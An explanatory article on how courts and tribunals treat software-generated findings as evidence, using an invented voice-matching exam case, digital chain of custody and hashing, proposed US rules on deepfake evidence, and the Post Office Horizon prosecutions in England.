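# Standards for accepting machine-generated findings as evidence of wrongdoing

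## How a computed result becomes an accusation

A machine finding is a conclusion that software computes from data. Examples include the statistic that links a suspect to a DNA sample, the shortfall in a shop's electronic accounts, the match between a face on camera and one in a police database, and the flag that marks a student's essay as copied. Criminal courts, employers, universities and sports bodies rely on such findings when they decide whether someone has done wrong. They apply rules that lawyers developed mostly for human witnesses and physical objects.

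In Britain, the Post Office scandal drew wide attention to the subject. Horizon, a faulty accounting system, reported discrepancies in the accounts of local post offices, and courts convicted hundreds of the people who ran them. In 2025 the Ministry of Justice published *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, a call for evidence on whether criminal courts in England and Wales should keep presuming that computers work.

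### One flag, from microphone to hearing

In an invented case, a professional body tests would-be interpreters by headset. Candidates are recorded reading a passage aloud when they register, and a computer records their spoken answers on exam day. Weeks later, the body runs a voice-matching program on both recordings to catch people who sent a stand-in. For one candidate, the program computes a similarity score of 41 out of 100. This is below the body's threshold of 50, so the program produces a report headed "different speaker". An official writes to the candidate alleging fraud, and a panel meets to decide whether to bar her from the profession.

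Errors can occur before the program runs. A clerk may have saved another person's answers under this candidate's number, so that the voices do differ but the accusation is false. The headset may have been faulty, or the candidate hoarse. *Machine Testimony* (2017), by the American law professor Andrea Roth, describes a similar problem in drink-driving cases, where an officer who runs a breath test too soon after the suspect vomits may measure alcohol left in the mouth instead of alcohol from the lungs.

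The program's score for this candidate may be unreliable if the sample recordings its developers trained it on included few speakers with her accent. Roth notes that the risk of error grows when there are few training examples or when later cases differ from them. Coding mistakes can also affect results. In Queensland, a "minor miscode" in DNA software affected the reported statistics in several cases, though generally by no more than a factor of ten.

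Someone chose the threshold of 50; it doesn't follow from acoustics. That choice also decided how many honest candidates to accuse in order to catch more cheats. Such settings can decide a case. In a 2007 Washington, D.C. appeal that Roth cites, a single threshold in the FBI's DNA analysis determined whether the test included or excluded the defendant.

The report that reaches the official has two words in place of the 41. Roth compares this kind of ambiguity to an eyewitness who says "damn sure" and means about 80%, while the listener hears 99%. Reporting the raw number would not remove the ambiguity by itself, since 41 is only a position on the program's own scale and not a 41% chance that the two voices belong to one person.

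The program only compared two voices, but the official's letter then alleges that the candidate arranged for someone else to sit the exam. Supporting that allegation requires ruling out a mislabelled file, a bad headset and a sore throat, and so far nobody has tried. At the hearing, the official can read the report aloud but cannot explain how the program reached its result. Roth, borrowing a phrase from American case law, calls expert witnesses in that position "mere scriveners". The panel may not press the point, either. In a later book chapter, *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence*, Roth observes that the people who decide the facts miss sources of error because algorithmic tools look objective and their workings are secret.

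### Recordings, computed results and expert opinions

The audio files in this case are data that a device recorded. The panel needs to know whether they are the right files and whether anyone has changed them. The score is a result that software computed from those files, so the panel must also ask whether the computation is reliable. The body might then hire a phonetician who listens to both recordings, measures pitch and vowel sounds with a program, and explains a conclusion. That conclusion is an expert's opinion, and the panel can ask the expert to defend it. A phonetician who merely reads out the score adds very little. One way to tell these two kinds of witness apart is to ask what would remain of the opinion if the score were wrong.

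Roth makes a similar point about forensic hair comparison, where critics blame the examiner's judgment because the examiner, not the microscope, makes the claim. American courts nonetheless tend to treat a program as the expert's method even when the expert only relays its output, so the expert faces any questioning. Output presented without an expert is technically exempt from the reliability test for expert methods. A proposed federal rule, Rule 707, is meant to close this gap.

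The Ministry of Justice wants any reform in England and Wales to cover only evidence that software generates. Its examples are accounting systems like Horizon, fraud and plagiarism detectors, and automated reports based on entries in hospital devices. It would exclude anything a device merely captures or records, such as text messages, photographs, breathalyser readouts and extraction reports from mobile phones. Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*, support the distinction. Without it, they argue, a court might have to certify that a phone was working every time someone produced a text message. They add that one item can produce both kinds of evidence. Camera footage is a recording, but if police run it through software that picks out firearms or vehicles, the software's output is a computed result.

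In *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, a submission to the same consultation, Stephen Mason (2025) doubts that anyone can separate the two, because recorded items also depend on layers of software. He cites James Christie, who bought a fish supper in Girvan, Scotland, and found that his bank statement placed the payment in Lynmouth, Devon, 450 miles away. The error could have come from the café's till, the bank, the card network, a mapping database, or a mismatch between two systems that each worked well alone.

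Mason seems right that sorting evidence by device is inadequate. A breathalyser readout looks like a recording, but Roth describes assumptions built into it, including a ratio for converting breath alcohol to blood alcohol that some defence experts say differs appreciably from person to person. Roth's own test depends on what a party wants the evidence to prove. Unlike the voice score, an email offered to prove what someone wrote does not depend on a calculation, because the email program, however complex, only passes on its user's words. Lawal and colleagues would also grade computed results by how much scrutiny they need, with the most for complex probabilistic systems such as face recognition, less for semi-automated tools and the least for regulated devices such as breathalysers.

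### Leads and proof

A low score is a good reason for the professional body to look further. It could review the identity check record from the exam-room door, watch the room's camera footage, or ask the candidate for a fresh voice sample. At this stage the score is a lead, and if it turns out to be wrong, the body has wasted some work and an innocent person has had an unpleasant week. A decision to punish needs proof, because a mistake there can end an innocent person's career.

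Some matches are weak even as leads. Lawal and colleagues recount a case in which police in Cleveland, Ohio, relied on a facial recognition match to get a warrant for a murder suspect's home, where they found the alleged weapon. The judge likened the match to a statement from an anonymous informant, held that it did not amount to probable cause, which American police need for a search, and refused to accept the weapon as evidence. The comparison is a good one because police can follow up an anonymous tip, but a tribunal cannot ask the informant how he knows.

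In the exam case, the more likely failure is that people treat the flag as increasingly conclusive even though nobody has added any evidence. The technical team passes it on as something to check, the official assumes the team has already checked it, and the panel receives it as the result of an investigation.

### What a tribunal has to decide

If the body goes to a hearing with the report alone, a court would first decide whether the report is admissible, meaning whether the court may consider it at all. English criminal courts require expert evidence to have a "sufficiently reliable scientific basis". For a voice-recognition result, Lawal and colleagues would require the party offering the evidence to show how often the system errs in each direction and how its makers trained or calibrated it. A party offering any item of evidence must also authenticate it, which means showing that it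 is what they say it is. Roth points out that authentication does not generally address accuracy, so a genuine printout from a bad program can pass.

After a court admits the report, jurors or magistrates separately decide its weight, which is how far it goes towards proving the disputed fact. They may give it no weight.

In jury systems, the judge rules on doubtful evidence beforehand, and jurors do not hear what the judge excludes. Where professional judges find the facts themselves, as in much of continental Europe, they tend to admit nearly everything and then decide how much weight to give it. Roth notes that Belgium and the Netherlands have no express law on satellite data and leave its admission to the judge, while German courts may require expert testimony. Mason recalls that audiences outside the common-law world quickly stopped listening when he brought up hearsay, the rule that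 restricts the use of statements from outside the courtroom. Disciplinary panels often work more like those continental judges. The Sport Integrity Commission's *Article 3*, part of New Zealand's anti-doping rules, lets the Commission prove its case by "any reliable means", though lie-detector results do not count. For the exam candidate, this probably means that no one will screen the report before the panel reads it, and her case will depend on how much weight the panel gives it.

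The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. In a criminal trial the prosecution bears it, as the House of Lords held in *Woolmington v DPP* in 1935. In a disciplinary case it normally falls on whoever brings the charge. Presumptions can shift part of the burden. English criminal courts presume that a computer worked correctly until there is evidence that it did not. In a Lords debate of March 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Baroness Kidron asked how an accused person could contest a faulty result without proper access to the system that produced it.

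The standard of proof sets how sure the tribunal must be. The traditional criminal formula is "beyond reasonable doubt". English judges now tell jurors that they must be "sure" of guilt, and official guidance treats the two phrases as meaning the same. People differ considerably over how sure that is. *The Crown Court Compendium and the criminal standard of proof* (McKeown, 2022) discusses a survey by the legal scholar Michael Zander in which three quarters of the public wanted a probability of at least 90%, while 5% would have accepted less than 70%. The respondents had not sat through a trial as jurors before answering. *Are you sure?* (McKeown, Keane and Stares, 2026) reports a more recent survey, which found a serious risk that jurors set the standard too high by understanding "sure" as "absolutely certain".

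Civil courts decide on the balance of probabilities, so a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not. Sports tribunals use "comfortable satisfaction", which Article 3 places above the balance of probabilities and below reasonable doubt. Article 3 also requires panels to bear in mind how serious the allegation is, and compares the standard to the one most countries apply to professional misconduct. If the exam panel thinks it 80% likely that a stand-in took the test, the charge succeeds on the balance of probabilities, could succeed or fail under comfortable satisfaction, and ought to fail in a criminal court.

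The anti-doping rules also shift the burden of proof between the two sides. The Commission must prove the violation, but the panel presumes that an accredited laboratory followed the international standard. The athlete can rebut this presumption by showing, on the balance of probabilities, that the laboratory departed from the standard in a way that could reasonably have caused the positive result. The Commission must then prove, to the panel's comfortable satisfaction, that the departure did not cause the result.

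### Testimony that nobody can cross-examine

Common-law courts test an accuser mainly by cross-examination, but a computed result cannot be cross-examined. *Machine Testimony* opens with the case of Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado. American officers arrested him near the Mexican border in 2003, and he insisted that he had been on the Mexican side. An officer had entered GPS coordinates into Google Earth, which placed a marker north of the border. A federal appeals court accepted in 2015 that a marker placed by hand would have been "classic hearsay". Because a program had placed this one, the court treated it much like a physical object, which the prosecution only has to authenticate.

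Roth thinks this misses the marker's purpose. The prosecution wanted the court to believe what the marker showed, as a party wants it to believe a witness. Human witnesses may lie, express themselves badly, forget or misperceive. Software has no intentions and does not forget, but it can mislead in comparable ways. People can design it to give false results, as Volkswagen engineers did with emissions readings. Its output can be ambiguous, or its analysis wrong. Calling the programmer as a witness is only a partial remedy, because the programmer of the voice matcher never heard the candidate speak and could not say from personal knowledge whether the voices differ.

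Roth does not argue for excluding machine evidence wholesale, partly because the failings of human witnesses led courts to rely on machines in the first place. The article suggests substitutes for cross-examination. Before trial, the accused might run the program with different inputs or see the results of earlier runs under other settings. For riskier machines, a court could require corroboration from independent evidence. Roth's later essay, *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, argues that American rules still give litigants too few chances to test machine evidence in these ways.

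Cheng and Nunn, whose work is described in Vanderbilt University's *How to cross examine a machine in court* (2019), see little reason to question the analyst who handled a particular sample when the lab treats every sample the same way. They would test the lab's procedures instead. Cheng also complains that courts admit routine business records, such as till receipts, without any equivalent of cross-examination. *Beyond Cross-Examination*, a response to the pair, welcomes many of their suggestions but rejects a sharp division between "persons" and "processes", because jurors need context to assess evidence of either sort. On any of these views, the exam candidate needs records, test results and access to the program more than she needs to cross-examine the official.

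Her panel therefore has to question the people who built the program, ran it and relied on it. A good answer to one question does not make up for a bad answer to another. For example, an unaltered recording and a working computer prove little if nobody tested the method on accents like hers.

- Is the data unaltered, so that the panel has the same recordings that the computer made on the day?
- Was the machine working properly when it processed them?
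- Is the method valid, in the sense that it gives the right answer often enough on voices whose owners the testers already know?
- Can the accused examine the recordings, the program and the records of how the body used it?
- Can anyone explain why this candidate scored 41?
- How much does the score prove, given the other evidence and the standard of proof?

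## Showing that the data has not been altered

In the weeks between the interpreters' exam and the hearing, the candidate's recording goes from the exam-room computer to a server, then to a technician, the voice-matching program and finally the panel. She can reasonably ask whether the panel has the same audio the headset picked up. To answer her, the professional body needs a chain of custody, which is a record of who held and processed an item from collection to hearing. For a knife, a labelled bag and a list of signatures may be enough. A digital file is harder to vouch for, because people with access can often change it without leaving a visible mark and what reaches a tribunal is usually a copy.

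### The steps from collection to hearing

ISO/IEC 27037, an international guideline from 2012, covers the early handling of digital evidence. The first step is identification, in which an investigator lists the devices and accounts that may hold relevant data and decides what to secure first. In the exam case, the list would include the exam computer, the server with the registration recordings, the record of who signed in at which desk, and the door camera, which may overwrite its footage after a few weeks.

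The investigator then either takes the device away or copies its data. Merely starting up the exam computer can change the dates stored with its files. An examiner therefore connects the disk through a write blocker, which allows the disk to be read but not changed, and copies every bit, including deleted files and apparently empty space. This is often impossible with phones and running servers, and the examiner may have to alter some data to get at the rest. The guideline requires a note of each unavoidable change, who made it and why.

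After copying the data, the examiner computes a hash of the original and of the copy. A hash is a short, fixed-length value calculated from a file, and matching hashes indicate an exact copy. One copy goes into secure storage while analysts work on another. The custody record identifies the item and lists who had access to it, when and where, and why anyone took it out.

The guideline stops there, and companion standards deal with analysis. But the recording still has some way to go. The voice matcher may accept only one audio format, so a technician converts the file, cuts the silences and perhaps filters out the hum of the air conditioning. Each operation produces a new file with a new hash. To connect them, the technician must log the hash of the input, the program with its version and settings, and the hash of the output. A second technician can then repeat the conversion and see whether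 the same file comes out. (Some programs write the current time into their output, in which case the hashes will differ and someone has to compare the audio itself.)

At the hearing, the body should produce the original recordings, the converted files, the hashes and the log. The candidate's expert can recompute the hashes on an ordinary laptop.

### What a matching hash proves

SHA-256 is a widely used hash function. It pads the file, splits it into 512-bit blocks and mixes each block into a running 256-bit value over 64 rounds. The final value is the hash, usually written as 64 characters. Its length is the same for files of any size.

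| Text | SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|
| hello | 2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824 |
| Hello | 185f8db32271fe25f561a6fc938b2e264306ec304eda518007d1764826381969 |

The two words differ by one bit in standard text encoding, but their hashes differ in 125 of 256 bits, about as many as two random values would. This is why a small edit to a recording shows up as clearly as a large one.

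Different files with the same hash must exist, since there are more possible files than hashes. A hash function is useful because finding a pair of such files should be infeasible. Researchers have constructed such pairs for two older functions, MD5 and SHA-1. A fraudster who prepared both files in advance could later swap one for the other, so an examiner whose tools still use MD5 should also record a SHA-256 value.

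Suppose a technician hashed the candidate's recording at 5 p.m. on exam day, and the panel's copy has the same hash. The panel then has an exact copy of the file as it existed at 5 p.m., but the match doesn't show what happened before then. The hashes would still match if a clerk had saved another person's answers under the candidate's number at noon, if someone had already cut the first minute, or if the voice was synthetic.

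A mismatch can also wrongly suggest tampering. Many messaging apps compress the photographs sent through them, which changes the hash even though the picture shows the same scene. The mismatch proves that the file changed, and the log has to record how.

### Certificates in place of witnesses

Since December 2017, two provisions of the US Federal Rules of Evidence have let a qualified person vouch for digital material in a signed certificate instead of testifying in court. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process or system, such as a server log showing that desk 12 began recording at 10:04. The certificate must show that the process produces an accurate result. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device, storage medium or file, and the certificate must describe a "process of digital identification", which in practice usually means comparing hashes. Under both rules,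 the party offering the evidence must notify the other side beforehand and let it inspect the material and the certificate.

The committee that drafts these rules warned that a certificate for computer output "does not preclude an objection that the information produced is unreliable". *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) repeats the warning in a draft note to Rule 707, the proposed reliability test for AI output. A certificate for the candidate's score of 41 would therefore not prevent a challenge to the voice matcher's accuracy. Rule 901(b)(9), another way to authenticate a system's output, has the same limit.

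### The low threshold and convincing fakes

Under Rule 901(a), a party authenticates an item with evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that it is what the party claims. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find the item genuine.

Papers that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) considered in May show how little proof a court may require that data is unaltered. In *Burnley v. Valentin*, the defendant said that a recorded phone call was a deepfake, a fabrication made with AI. A federal court in Virginia held a hearing and found the recording authentic because a witness knew the defendant's voice. The committee's reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, objects that deepfakes can fool such witnesses.

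A working draft of a new Rule 901(c), which Furman sets out in full, would deal with suspected AI fabrications in two steps. The challenger must first present evidence, not just an accusation, from which a reasonable person could find that AI fabricated all or part of the item. If the challenger succeeds, the party offering the item must persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. According to the draft note, testimony from a witness who vouches for the item will not ordinarily meet that standard. Jurors would still hear the challenger's arguments about any item that passed.

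Committee members disagreed about how hard the first requirement would be to meet. Furman thought a defendant might meet it fairly easily, for example with a sworn statement that he was not the person in the video. Elizabeth Shapiro of the Department of Justice asked how anyone could ever meet it if the fakes are undetectable. Capra answered that circumstances, such as the device an item came from, can reveal a fake. In September he proposed listing eight warning signs in the note. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, points out that a person could see or hear at most two of them in the item itself. The rest include odd timestamps, a missing original file and gaps in the chain of custody. Under the draft, then, careless record-keeping could help a challenger force the higher standard on a party whose recording is genuine.

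### Why the committee has waited

The committee is holding back mainly because few cases have turned up. Of the 931 federal trial judges who answered a Federal Judicial Center survey (a 45% response rate), only fifteen reported a deepfake challenge. Some members added that presenting fake evidence is already a crime and that courts have long coped with forged signatures. Shapiro feared that a special rule would encourage deepfake claims, delay trials and force the government to hire experts routinely. She also argued that the race between makers and detectors of fakes could look quite different in two years.

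Furman replied that AI fakes are easy to make and hard to detect, and that jurors struggle to disregard a recording of a defendant doing something. Rulemaking is also slow, so even if the committee had published the draft in the summer of 2026, it would not have taken effect until December 2028. Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge who helped propose the original Rule 901(c), made a similar case in 2024. In Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*, he agrees that caution is right but says some change is necessary because so many people can now produce convincing fakes.

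The survey counts only the fakes that somebody suspected, so it supports waiting less strongly than it appears to. Brinsa describes a Texas case in which an informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that led to another person's indictment. The government later had the case dismissed without giving a reason on the docket, and the fabrication was revealed in open court only at the informant's sentencing for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that the informant used AI. The committee learned of the case because one judge mentioned it in a survey response.

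State court decisions offer evidence both for and against the need for a new rule. In *State v. Amyda*, an Iowa appeals court upheld the use of a video of sexual abuse because the defendant offered only speculation that it was a deepfake. The draft's first step would have led to the same result, which suggests that judges can reject unsupported claims without a new rule. In *Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield*, a California judge threw out a lawsuit after the plaintiffs submitted videos in which the mouth movements did not match the words. The judge also suspected their other exhibits but lacked the time, funding and technical expertise to check them. Better fakes would leave many courts unable to check exhibits they suspect.

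When the committee met in Boston on 15 October 2026, Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, told it that she does not expect a scientific method for detecting AI images to exist in future. Devin Norder of Meta said that people cannot distinguish the output of recent models from authentic material. Brinsa notes that both companies work on labels for AI content, and he treats their view as a prediction. Their view also bears on the rules more widely, because these leave authenticity to human judgment on the unstated premise that people can tell genuine from synthetic media well enough, as an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) observes.

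The draft went into that meeting unapproved. In November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project. For now, federal judges can apply only the low threshold of Rule 901(a).

Ontario may act sooner. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) describes a proposed rule for civil cases under which courts would presume undisclosed AI-generated material inadmissible. The presumption applies only once a court has found that AI generated the material, so it doesn't help courts detect such material. Guidance from the Canadian Judicial Council instead relies on existing tools, including chain of custody. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) explains that the Council is equally worried about people who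 dismiss genuine recordings as fakes. In *R. v. Medow*, an Ontario court accepted that deepfake technology is improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

### Where custody breaks in practice

The most serious gap is often the time before anyone computes a hash. In *United States v. Martinez*, a defendant who said that wiretap recordings were fabricated asked to inspect the original capture equipment. The court refused, reasoning that the government could authenticate the recordings and that he could put his argument to the jury. A later hash could not have answered his complaint, because it concerned the moment of capture. Open-source investigators face a similar gap with online videos, which a platform may have re-encoded before anyone saved a copy.

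Lars Daniel, a forensic examiner whose article appears in the papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, recommends examining the phone or computer that supposedly made a recording, because software that inspects only the file performs much worse on real-world material than in the laboratory. Another approach is the C2PA standard, under which a camera attaches a cryptographic record to a photograph as it takes it. The record shows which device took the picture and what edits followed. Several large camera makers have joined this or related efforts, but Daniel says the vast majority of photographs submitted as evidence carry no such record.

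Converting a file can alter evidence even when nobody is dishonest. At Kyle Rittenhouse's murder trial in Wisconsin in 2021, the defence discovered that its copy of a drone video was about a third the size of the prosecution's and much less sharp. The prosecution blamed compression during a transfer between phones. Comparing the files' hashes on receipt would have revealed the difference. Filtering needs the same attention in the exam case, because a setting that removes background hum may also remove part of a voice.

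Finally, the custody log is also a file that can be altered, and the organisation making the accusation often keeps it. The Post Office long denied that anyone could alter its branch accounts remotely, but in 2019 the High Court in London found that staff at Fujitsu, which supplied the Horizon system, could insert, edit or delete branch data without the postmaster's knowledge. Hashing the accounts after such a change would not have revealed it.

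### Append-only logs and trusted timestamps

An append-only log lets people add entries but makes later changes detectable. In a common design, each entry after the first includes the hash of the one before it. In the exam case, entry 1 might state that the computer saved the recording at 10:04 and give the file's hash. Entry 2 would record the transfer to the server and include the hash of entry 1. If an administrator later changes 10:04 to 10:40, the hash of entry 1 no longer matches the value in entry 2. Updating that value changes the hash of entry 2, which then no longer matches the value in entry 3.

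An administrator who controls the whole log can alter an entry and recompute every link. The body therefore has to give the latest hash, at regular intervals, to someone it does not control, who does not need to see the entries. If anyone later rewrites the entries covered by that hash, the recomputed hash will not match the outsider's copy. Changes made to an entry before the next handover remain undetectable, so if the body hands over the hash once a month, its staff have up to a month to alter an entry.

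Trusted timestamps also rely on an outsider. The body sends the hash of a recording to a timestamping service, which adds the time and signs both with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature using the service's public key. If the signature is valid, and the service kept its clock accurate and its key secret, the recording existed no later than the stated time. The recording may be much older, though, and it may have been faked before it was timestamped.

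Neither method can show that a log is complete, because an event that nobody recorded leaves no broken link. Investigators can look for omissions by comparing the log with records that someone else keeps, such as the network provider's. The same problem arises after an AI incident if the developer's own logs are the main evidence. For the interpreters' exam, the computer could send each recording's hash to a timestamping service as the candidate finishes, which would expose any later substitution by the body's staff. The panel would still need the sign-in sheet, the door camera or a witness from the room to find out whether the file originally had the right person's name on it.

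## Who must prove that the computer was working

A good custody record can show that the interpreters' voice-matching program received the right recordings, but not that the computer processed them correctly. If nobody knows whether it did, the court has to decide the point against one side, and the rule in English criminal law about which side that should be has changed.

### Section 69 and the case for repeal

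Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 put the burden of proof on the party offering computer evidence. According to the Ministry of Justice's call for evidence, a computer-produced document was admissible as evidence of a fact stated in it only if that party showed there were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made the statement inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly at all material times, or that any fault could not have affected the document or its accuracy.

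Courts made this requirement easier to satisfy than it sounds. In *R v Shephard* (1993), a shoplifting case that depended on till rolls, the House of Lords accepted evidence about the tills from a store detective who was not a computer expert. A signed certificate from someone responsible for the computer could also be enough. But defendants could still litigate trivial faults. In *DPP v McKeown* (1997), a breath-test machine's clock was wrong, and the case went to the House of Lords, which ruled that the error didn't matter because the alcohol reading did not depend on the clock.

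In 1997 the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, recommended repealing section 69 without replacing it. It argued that most computer errors either were immediately obvious or came from someone typing in wrong data, and that section 69 was little help with either. Computers were also becoming so complex and interconnected that few witnesses could honestly vouch for them. Someone who received a printout from another organisation's machine might have no way of finding out how it had been running.

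The last two points were fair, and they are stronger today. The claim about errors was a generalisation about how software fails, and Horizon turned out to be a counterexample with serious consequences. Computer Weekly, the magazine that first reported the sub-postmasters' complaints, notes that the Post Office supported the repeal of section 69. Parliament repealed it through the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999, and the repeal took effect in 2000, while the Post Office was still installing Horizon in its branches.

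### How the presumption shifts the burden

After section 69 was repealed, courts returned to the common-law presumption that a machine was working properly, which they had long applied to devices such as speedometers and traffic lights. If the accused can show that the software may not have been working correctly, the prosecution must prove that it was.

The accused only has to raise a real possibility of error, but evidence of one can be hard to find. Any driver at the junction can see that a traffic light is stuck on red, whereas a fault in an accounting system may be visible only to the engineers who hold its error logs. To obtain those logs, the accused has to persuade the prosecution or the judge that they are relevant. That usually means explaining what went wrong, which the accused needs the logs to find out. American defendants who ask for a program's source code face much the same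 problem.

The sub-postmasters were self-employed people who ran local branches, often from a village shop. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* notes that they lacked the computing and forensic accounting skills to locate a fault, and calls rebutting the presumption "unreasonably difficult bordering on oppressive".

A system's general reliability does not prove that it was right in a particular case, though the presumption also encourages that argument. Suppose that a network of 14,000 branches produces one set of accounts per branch each month, and that the software creates a false shortfall in one set in every 10,000. That is about 17 false shortfalls a year. Almost every user would truthfully call the system reliable, but investigators look only at branches that report shortfalls, so all 17 would be among the cases they examine.

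### From a shortfall on a screen to a theft charge

Horizon recorded each transaction at the counter and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. At the end of an accounting period, the sub-postmaster counted what was there and entered the total. If the count was lower than Horizon's figure, the system reported a shortfall.

The Post Office generally treated the shortfall as a debt and told the sub-postmaster to pay it. Some paid from their savings. Others declared cash they did not have, because the branch could not start its next trading period until the accounts balanced. That declaration could support a charge of false accounting, and the supposedly missing money could support a charge of theft. The Post Office, the supposed victim, investigated and prosecuted most of these cases itself. Jo Hamilton, who ran a shop in Hampshire, pleaded guilty to false accounting over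 a shortfall of about £36,000 after the Post Office agreed to drop the theft charge.

Seema Misra fought the Post Office's accusation that she had stolen almost £75,000 from her branch in Surrey, and she went on trial at Guildford Crown Court in October 2010. Her lawyers asked repeatedly for records of Horizon's faults. The prosecution handed over some transaction data and information about one known bug that had affected a branch at Callendar Square in Falkirk. Gareth Jenkins, an engineer at Fujitsu, told the jury that this bug had not affected Misra's accounts. Judges refused applications to halt the case over the missing disclosure.

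The jury did not hear about another bug, the "receipts and payments mismatch", which Fujitsu and Post Office staff had discussed shortly before the trial. They recorded in a note that it affected about 40 branches and warned that publicity could give branches "ammunition to blame Horizon". Evidence at the later public inquiry showed that a paper about the bug had reached a Post Office lawyer three days before the trial began. The bug occurred in a newer version of Horizon than the one that produced Misra's figures, so disclosing it would not have proved those figures wrong, but it would have given her lawyers a good reason to ask what else Fujitsu knew.

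In summing up, the judge told jurors that there was no direct evidence that Misra had taken money. Investigators had no camera footage of a theft and no sign of unusual spending. The case therefore depended on whether the jury trusted Horizon, which the prosecution presented as a proven system used in thousands of branches. The jury convicted Misra, who was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

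### What the High Court and the Court of Appeal found

About 550 sub-postmasters sued the Post Office together. In *Bates v Post Office (No 6)*, decided in December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser held that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so many times. He found that the original version, in use until 2010, was "not remotely robust", and that its replacement was only slightly better in its early years. Experts for both sides agreed that there was strong evidence of 12 to 29 bugs causing lasting discrepancies in branch accounts. In one incident, a member of staff was moving £8,000 between branches when the screen failed to clear. Horizon recorded the transfer four times, which left a false shortfall of £24,000.

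Much of the proof came from Fujitsu's Known Error Log, which held thousands of entries that support staff used to recognise and work around problems. The Post Office had resisted disclosing the log, disputing its relevance and questioning whether the Post Office had any right to demand it from Fujitsu. Fraser compared the Post Office's insistence on Horizon's reliability to maintaining that the earth is flat. He also found that Fujitsu staff could secretly alter branch data, which cast doubt on the records themselves.

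Getting this far took hundreds of claimants, a commercial funder and years of litigation. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, of which about £46 million went on legal and funding costs. One sub-postmaster on legal aid probably could not have done the same work before a criminal trial.

In *Hamilton v Post Office* in April 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions it considered. It held that the Post Office had known of serious questions about Horizon's reliability and had failed to investigate them or disclose what it knew. In the cases that depended on Horizon, the court held that these failures had made a fair trial impossible and called the prosecutions an affront to its conscience. It also found that the Post Office "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof" by treating a computed shortfall as a real loss and leaving the accused to show otherwise. The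 court upheld the other three convictions because Horizon's reliability had not been essential to those cases.

More than 900 sub-postmasters faced prosecution between 1999 and 2015, according to *Government review use digital evidence courts following Post Office scandal*. By early 2024 the courts had overturned only about a hundred convictions. Parliament then passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024, which quashed the remaining eligible convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. The Act covers theft, false accounting and similar offences allegedly committed between September 1996 and the end of 2018, but excludes convictions that the Court of Appeal had already upheld. Scotland passed its own law. Ministers accepted that some guilty people would probably benefit, but preferred that to making hundreds of others wait for individual appeals.

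In February 2026 the Labour peer Lord Beamish told the House of Lords about a Northumberland postmistress whom the Post Office had prosecuted in 1998 and who had only just received the letter clearing her name (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, 2026). He has also campaigned for people whom the Post Office accused on the basis of Capture, an earlier accounting program that ran from floppy disks. In March, Parallel Parliament records, he said that there were fewer than 30 such cases and that the Post Office was opposing the first to reach the Court of Appeal.

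### Would section 69 have saved them?

Hamilton told Computer Weekly that the prosecution should have to prove the computer was working. Bringing back section 69 is the simplest way to require that, and *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), a briefing by the law reform charity JUSTICE, argues for an amendment that would have done so.

The history of section 69 is less encouraging than its supporters suggest. It was in force while branches used Capture, and was still in force in 1998, when the Post Office prosecuted the Northumberland postmistress. After the repeal, Fujitsu staff kept a close copy of its wording in their standard witness statements, declaring that the system had been operating properly at all material times, or that any fault had not affected the information in it. A version of this wording was still in a statement for the *Bates* trial in 2019. If section 69 had been in force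 throughout, the Post Office could probably have satisfied many courts with the statements it was already using. A defence lawyer could have challenged those statements, but would still have needed the error logs to do it well.

Ministers have mostly raised a different objection, that changing the burden of proof could cause delays. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, read out in the Lords two almost identical warnings from ministers in successive governments, one Conservative and one Labour. Both said that nearly all cases now involve computer evidence, so a change could hold up prosecutions everywhere. She replied that if computer evidence is so pervasive, it matters even more that it can be tested in law.

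The fear of delay is reasonable for drink-driving cases. Magistrates deal with many of them, and hearing an engineer in each would achieve little. But breath-test machines used at police stations already need government approval, and the Ministry has proposed excluding their readouts from any reform. The objection about delay is much weaker for a company's private accounting system, which no regulator has approved and whose records might be the only evidence that a crime took place.

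### Error logs, tiers and the disclosure argument

In 2020 the barrister Paul Marshall, who represented Misra in her appeal, Stephen Mason, James Christie and several computer scientists proposed disclosure in two stages. The party relying on a system would first hand over the system's known error logs, records of software changes, security procedures and any audits. If these showed that the system was well managed and gave no sign of a relevant fault, the court could generally accept the output. If the records were missing or raised concerns, that party would have to prove that none of the problems could have affected the evidence.

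The proposal would have given Misra's lawyers the Known Error Log without first requiring them to guess what was in it. But it has drawbacks. Error logs can run to thousands of technical entries that only someone with the right expertise can interpret, and a supplier may regard them as confidential. A short log could also mean that the company recorded faults poorly, so courts would need to examine how it kept the log as well as what the log contained. Harold Thimbleby, one of the computer scientists in the group, goes further in *A framework to update the Common Law presumption* (2025) and argues that digital technology and its developers need regulating.

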